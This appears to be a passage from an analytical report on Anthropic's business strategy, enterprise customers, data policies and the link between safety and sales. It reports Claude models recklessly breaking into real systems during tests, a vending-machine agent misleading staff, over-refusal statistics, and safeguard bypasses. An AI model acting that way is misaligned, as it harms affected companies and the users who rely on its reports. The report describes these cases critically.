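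Most customers can cut their spending quickly. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter. It owed $69.8 billion over the next twelve months, almost all for computing. Consumer subscribers can cancel too, but each one who does costs Anthropic $20 a month, while a large company that cuts its spending can cost it millions.

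### Why businesses chose Claude

The choice of customers explains only part of this growth. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, argues that software engineers were the ideal first market because the programs they write often call an AI model themselves. If an engineer uses Claude Code to build a tool that sorts email, that tool may use paid tokens every day. Hobart adds that the heaviest enterprise users of Claude Code, at the 95th percentile, spend about 20 times as much a month as enterprise users who do not use it.

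Model quality also matters a great deal. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when Claude compared less well with its rivals. Anthropic was selling to the same kinds of customer in both quarters, so its focus on business cannot explain the slowdown. Price also played a part. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI used discounts to win work from Anthropic customers such as Replit and Rippling.

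Data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, offer a check on Anthropic's own figures. In early December 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic 60 to 40 in spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time. By March 2026, Anthropic had more than 73 percent of that spending, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April. The data cover only Ramp's clients, and may count a company that buys Claude through Amazon as an Amazon customer. They also predate Anthropic's slower third quarter.

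Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, also warned that Anthropic earns more when businesses use expensive models, even where cheaper ones would do. His data deserve more weight than Menlo Ventures' survey of 495 American business decision-makers, mentioned in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

### Consumers and the interest in health

Anthropic remained far behind OpenAI and Google with consumers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini, as reported in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

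Krieger's choice led to that gap, but OpenAI's behaviour suggests the choice was a good one. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering a tighter focus on business customers after spreading its efforts across video generators, browsers and devices. OpenAI had the largest consumer audience in AI, and it would have had less reason to consider this if that audience were paying enough. But the audience still had value, since OpenAI had said it expected to earn more than Anthropic in 2026.

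Krieger has become more interested in consumers since joining Labs. In May 2026 he told Sources that Anthropic should do more in health. He said Opus 4.7 had made AI analysis of genetic and laboratory data "actually useful versus cute", and pointed to a partnership with the health-testing company Function Health as a starting point. He also expected some consumer hits to come from other companies' connectors, after a nonprofit search tool briefly rose to the top of Anthropic's list.

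Health would be a new market for Anthropic, but it fits what Krieger had said before. Someone who wants to understand a blood test has a specific problem, and helping them is closer to work than to entertainment. He had also said on Lenny's Podcast that he expected more consumer uses later. His comments are weak evidence of a wider turn towards consumers, because he no longer runs Anthropic's main products. Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign in early 2026, which promised that Claude would stay free of advertising, is stronger evidence.

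## How trust, data handling and reliability relate to Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic's executives also attribute its success with businesses to its work on AI safety, which they say makes Claude easier to sell. If they are right, Anthropic rarely has to choose between its mission and its revenue. That would be convenient for a company whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought OpenAI put commercial products ahead of safety.

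### The argument and who makes it

"Businesses value trust and reliability", Dario Amodei said in an interview for Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas and used to lead its sales, told Salesforce in an interview at the Dreamforce conference in October 2025 that companies most need reliability, security, trust and a model that can accurately process a lot of context.

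The same research makes a model both safer and more dependable. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between the two. Alignment research, for example, tries to make models follow people's intentions, which is also what a bank wants when it gives Claude instructions. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and uses separate models to screen prompts and answers for attempts to get round its rules. This screening can also help stop someone from extracting a company's secrets.

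Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a 2026 talk at Stanford that it is "really good for business to be safe", because businesses avoid risk and do not want unpredictable software (McDowell, 2026).

Sales in turn support safety. In October 2026 Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He described a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards across the industry, and said this works far better if that company is at the frontier. Staying there takes enormous computing power, which customers help pay for.

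There is some evidence that safety attracts customers. Nick Johnston of Salesforce told Kahn that the company's clients in finance and health care had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Salesforce sells products that use Claude, so Johnston is not a neutral source. Kahn also found that customers were choosing Claude largely because it did their work better, especially coding. Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations.

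The weak point is that "safety" covers several things. Jensen's test was "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Anthropic's founders also want to prevent models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. Buyers clearly pay for the first kind of safety, but there is less evidence that they pay for the rest. Jensen said at Dreamforce that people deciding whether to invest in AI used to ask her about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, but that those questions had "really gone away".

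A dangerous model can also pass Jensen's test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Although the models were doing what the testers had asked, Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

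### How far Krieger makes the same case

Krieger has come close to this argument, but his version is more about product design. At the Decagon event in October 2025, as chief product officer, he linked Anthropic's research to the two abilities behind Claude's success in coding and customer service: working on long tasks and dealing well with people. In *Mike Krieger & Jesse Zhang*, he says Anthropic needs both to build powerful AI "safely and responsibly". This connects sales to Anthropic's research, but the ability to work on long tasks is not a safety feature. A model that can work alone for a day is more useful than one that needs constant help, but it is also harder to supervise.

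Four months earlier, on Lenny's Podcast, Krieger had discussed safety, but not as part of his case for serving developers and other builders. He said he had joined Anthropic because his children would grow up with AI and he wanted to help it go well. He also endorsed an internal warning against optimising too much for Claude's likability, since Claude might start flattering people or prolonging conversations for no good reason. Dario Amodei made a similar point about incentives when he told Kahn that companies that depend on advertising have a reason to make their products addictive.

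In March 2025 Krieger, Anthropic's head of product, told people choosing between jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that Anthropic put more emphasis on alignment and safety. According to The Verge, he added that this showed "a little bit less" in its products than in its research. His remark makes it harder to believe that customers choose Claude mainly for its safety. Customers may still benefit from more safety work than they notice, because some of it is invisible when it succeeds.

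By the time of the Cisco AI Summit in February 2026, Krieger had moved to Labs. A blog post, *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026), summarises his message as a warning that companies harm themselves if they give an agent autonomy without a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can damage. In the blogger's paraphrase, the right permissions and connectors turn a bare saw into a saw in a workshop with clamps and an emergency stop. Cisco's own recap leaves this out and says that companies learn faster by testing AI on critical workflows than on small pilots. The two messages are compatible, but testing on critical workflows makes permissions more important, because a mistake in payroll does more harm than a mistake in a demonstration.

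In a 2026 interview, Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, Krieger discussed OpenClaw, an agent that people give very broad access to their tools. He wanted something between OpenClaw and products that ask permission at every step, an agent that would be powerful but "not likely to email every single one of your contacts". Krieger, then, sees safety largely as setting limits that let people trust an agent with more work.

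### Hallucination, moderation and refusals

In September 2024, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked Krieger whether businesses could rely on software that hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact. Krieger thought Anthropic had "a really good shot" at making it reliable enough, mainly by giving Claude tools. He described an enterprise customer who wanted to analyse a CSV file but did not trust Claude to do the sums, and preferred that it write Python code to do them. A correct program gives the same total every time, while a language model may guess when adding up a long column. Anthropic changed Claude.ai so that Claude would recognise such tasks more often and explain its limitations.

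Krieger admired a parenting app that answered factual questions only when it found support in its own material. He imagined highlighting the parts of an answer that came from the user's documents, to distinguish them from what the model had learned in training. He did not think any of this would eliminate hallucination, but he hoped the remaining mistakes would be "predictably shaped", so that people would know when to be careful.

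Krieger also saw some value in unpredictability. During a test with a customer, Claude could not access a to-do list, so it set a 48-hour timer as a reminder instead. Krieger admired its creativity, though a compliance officer might be less comfortable with software that devises its own workarounds.

An experiment at Anthropic's headquarters had more serious failures. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of vending machines. According to Kahn, the model told staff to pay into an account that did not exist and offered a 25 percent discount to all Anthropic employees, who made up almost all of its customers. Today's models are much more capable, but the experiment shows that safety training does not guarantee reliability.

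Krieger's best example of safety delaying a product involved a delay of only a week and a half. In 2024 he wanted to let people publish Artifacts, the documents and small apps that Claude makes alongside a chat. Anthropic held back the launch to build ways to report and remove harmful content, and to decide how sharing should work on company accounts. Krieger also recalled an early employee telling a staff meeting that it would be a good outcome if the mission succeeded and the company failed. That is strong evidence of sincerity, though a customer signing a three-year contract may want the company to survive.

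Too much caution can also drive customers away. Krieger said in March 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 would refuse requests 45 percent less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's launch announcement specified that the reduction was in unnecessary refusals. A pharmacist asking which dose of a drug is dangerous needs an answer, so fewer unnecessary refusals make Claude more useful without making it less safe. But the figure does not measure how reliably the model still refused dangerous requests.

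### What Anthropic does with customers' data

Anthropic's promise about training has become more qualified. Its 2024 launch announcement for the Enterprise plan said, "We do not train Claude on your conversations and content." Its current sales page, *The frontier, on every desk*, says it does not train on customers' data "by default". The new wording allows for training when a customer permits it, for example by sending feedback on an answer, but does not mean that Anthropic now trains on business data without permission. Buyers should ask who can give that permission, because an employee who clicks a feedback button may be sharing a whole conversation.

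In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its free and individual paid plans unless users opted out. It would keep data for five years if users allowed training, and for the existing 30 days if they didn't. The Team and Enterprise plans and the API were exempt. A contract that an employee pastes into a personal account may therefore have much weaker protection than it would in the company's account. Enterprise customers can now block personal Claude accounts on their networks.

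In 2025, Anthropic's standard practice was to delete API prompts and answers within 30 days. Enterprise customers can set their own retention period for chats, and some API customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which Anthropic does not store their text after answering. Health-care companies no longer need zero data retention to use the API with patient data, because they can sign an agreement under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, without it.

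Some safety work depends on keeping data. In its 2025 terms, Anthropic reserved the right to keep conversations for up to two years if its automated checks flagged them as breaking its rules. Kahn reports that Anthropic's investigators caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Koreans using it to fraudulently get IT jobs. Krieger had described similar monitoring in 2024, saying that if an API customer's activity suddenly rose, Anthropic would look into it and might contact them. Anthropic could not do this as well if it deleted everything immediately. Safety therefore conflicts with privacy here, and a law firm with confidential files might prefer more privacy.

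Promises about training and retention also do not protect data from intruders. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached conversations, source code or model weights, the files that contain a trained model. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

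Anthropic says the most sensitive customer data stayed safe, but both sides agree that outsiders got in. Alignment research would have done little to prevent that, so customers have to judge Anthropic's ordinary security separately from its reputation for AI safety.

### Faults and sudden changes

In August and early September 2025, many developers complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. This affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of high demand.

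Anthropic's own tests had failed to show the problem clearly, and its privacy rules slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read users' conversations. Protecting data therefore made Claude less reliable for a while, although many companies would accept that tradeoff. Anthropic also publishes uptime, the share of time its services are available, but uptime would not have revealed these faults because the servers were still responding, only with worse answers than usual.

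Product changes that go as planned can also disrupt customers. Krieger told Every that Anthropic released a big redesign of Claude.ai about six months after he became chief product officer. It received plenty of praise, but an angry customer wrote that they had just recorded 20 hours of training videos for their company and would have to redo them all. Anthropic later considered removing Styles, a little-used feature for setting how Claude writes, and found that a few companies depended on it. At one of them, the chief executive had written a house style for every employee.

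Krieger's remedy was "enterprise toggles", switches that let an administrator turn new features off. Companies could do this with Cowork from its first day. But the product would keep changing, which Krieger called "the bet you're taking by working with us". He thought customers accepted this, since they would commit to a year of AI software only if they expected it to improve.

The switches help a company that is not ready for a new agent, but they would not have saved the 20 hours of video, because turning off a new feature does not restore an old design. To handle a redesign, customers would need advance notice and a period when both versions work. Krieger suggested such a transition for companies rebuilding their own products, with Claude helping to run the two versions side by side.

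### When safety costs sales

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the clearest case of a customer wanting fewer limits. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened the company's business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued.

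Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because, he said, current models were not reliable enough for them. Anthropic and its customer could have agreed on that and still disagreed about who should decide. He later listed the dispute among Anthropic's costly choices for safety, along with strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

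A second conflict was over Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in spring 2026 because it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic wanted to give companies time to fix vulnerable software first. Daniela Amodei said that safety and business had been completely aligned "until pretty recently", but that customers now wanted a model Anthropic was not ready to sell them. She described the tension as one of timing.

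Krieger, by then co-lead of Labs, rejected the idea that Anthropic was deliberately holding Mythos back. He told Sources in May that people at the company believed they should be able to release a model of that class safely, and that "the fact that we haven't yet is bad". He seems to have meant that the safeguards were not good enough yet, not that Anthropic should have released Mythos without them. On this view, Anthropic can sell a new model only once its safeguards are good enough, which ties safety work to revenue more strongly than a good reputation does.

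In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon allegedly found a way past Fable's safeguards. TechCrunch's *The US banned Anthropic's Fable 5 release* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the same methods worked on other models, and that security researchers called the order dangerous in an open letter. That week Krieger insisted to Big Technology Podcast that Anthropic's safety warnings were material and not marketing. But a government that takes those warnings seriously has a reason to intervene. Mythos soon returned, but the withdrawal interrupted supply for any company that had built a product on either model, regardless of who was right about the risk.

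It is also hard to tell how much of Anthropic's sales revenue helps make AI safer. In December 2025 Krieger told Kahn that Anthropic would build tailored products only if they helped solve a hard problem in general intelligence or sped up progress towards superhuman AI. Neither test mentions safety. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic in October 2026 for spending heavily on faster AI research and for abandoning a commitment to slow down on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that Anthropic needed a more flexible policy.

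A month later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, and most of its revenue came from recent models. Customers keep the models they already use, so a short pause should cost Anthropic little, but a long one would give them a reason to try rivals' newer models.
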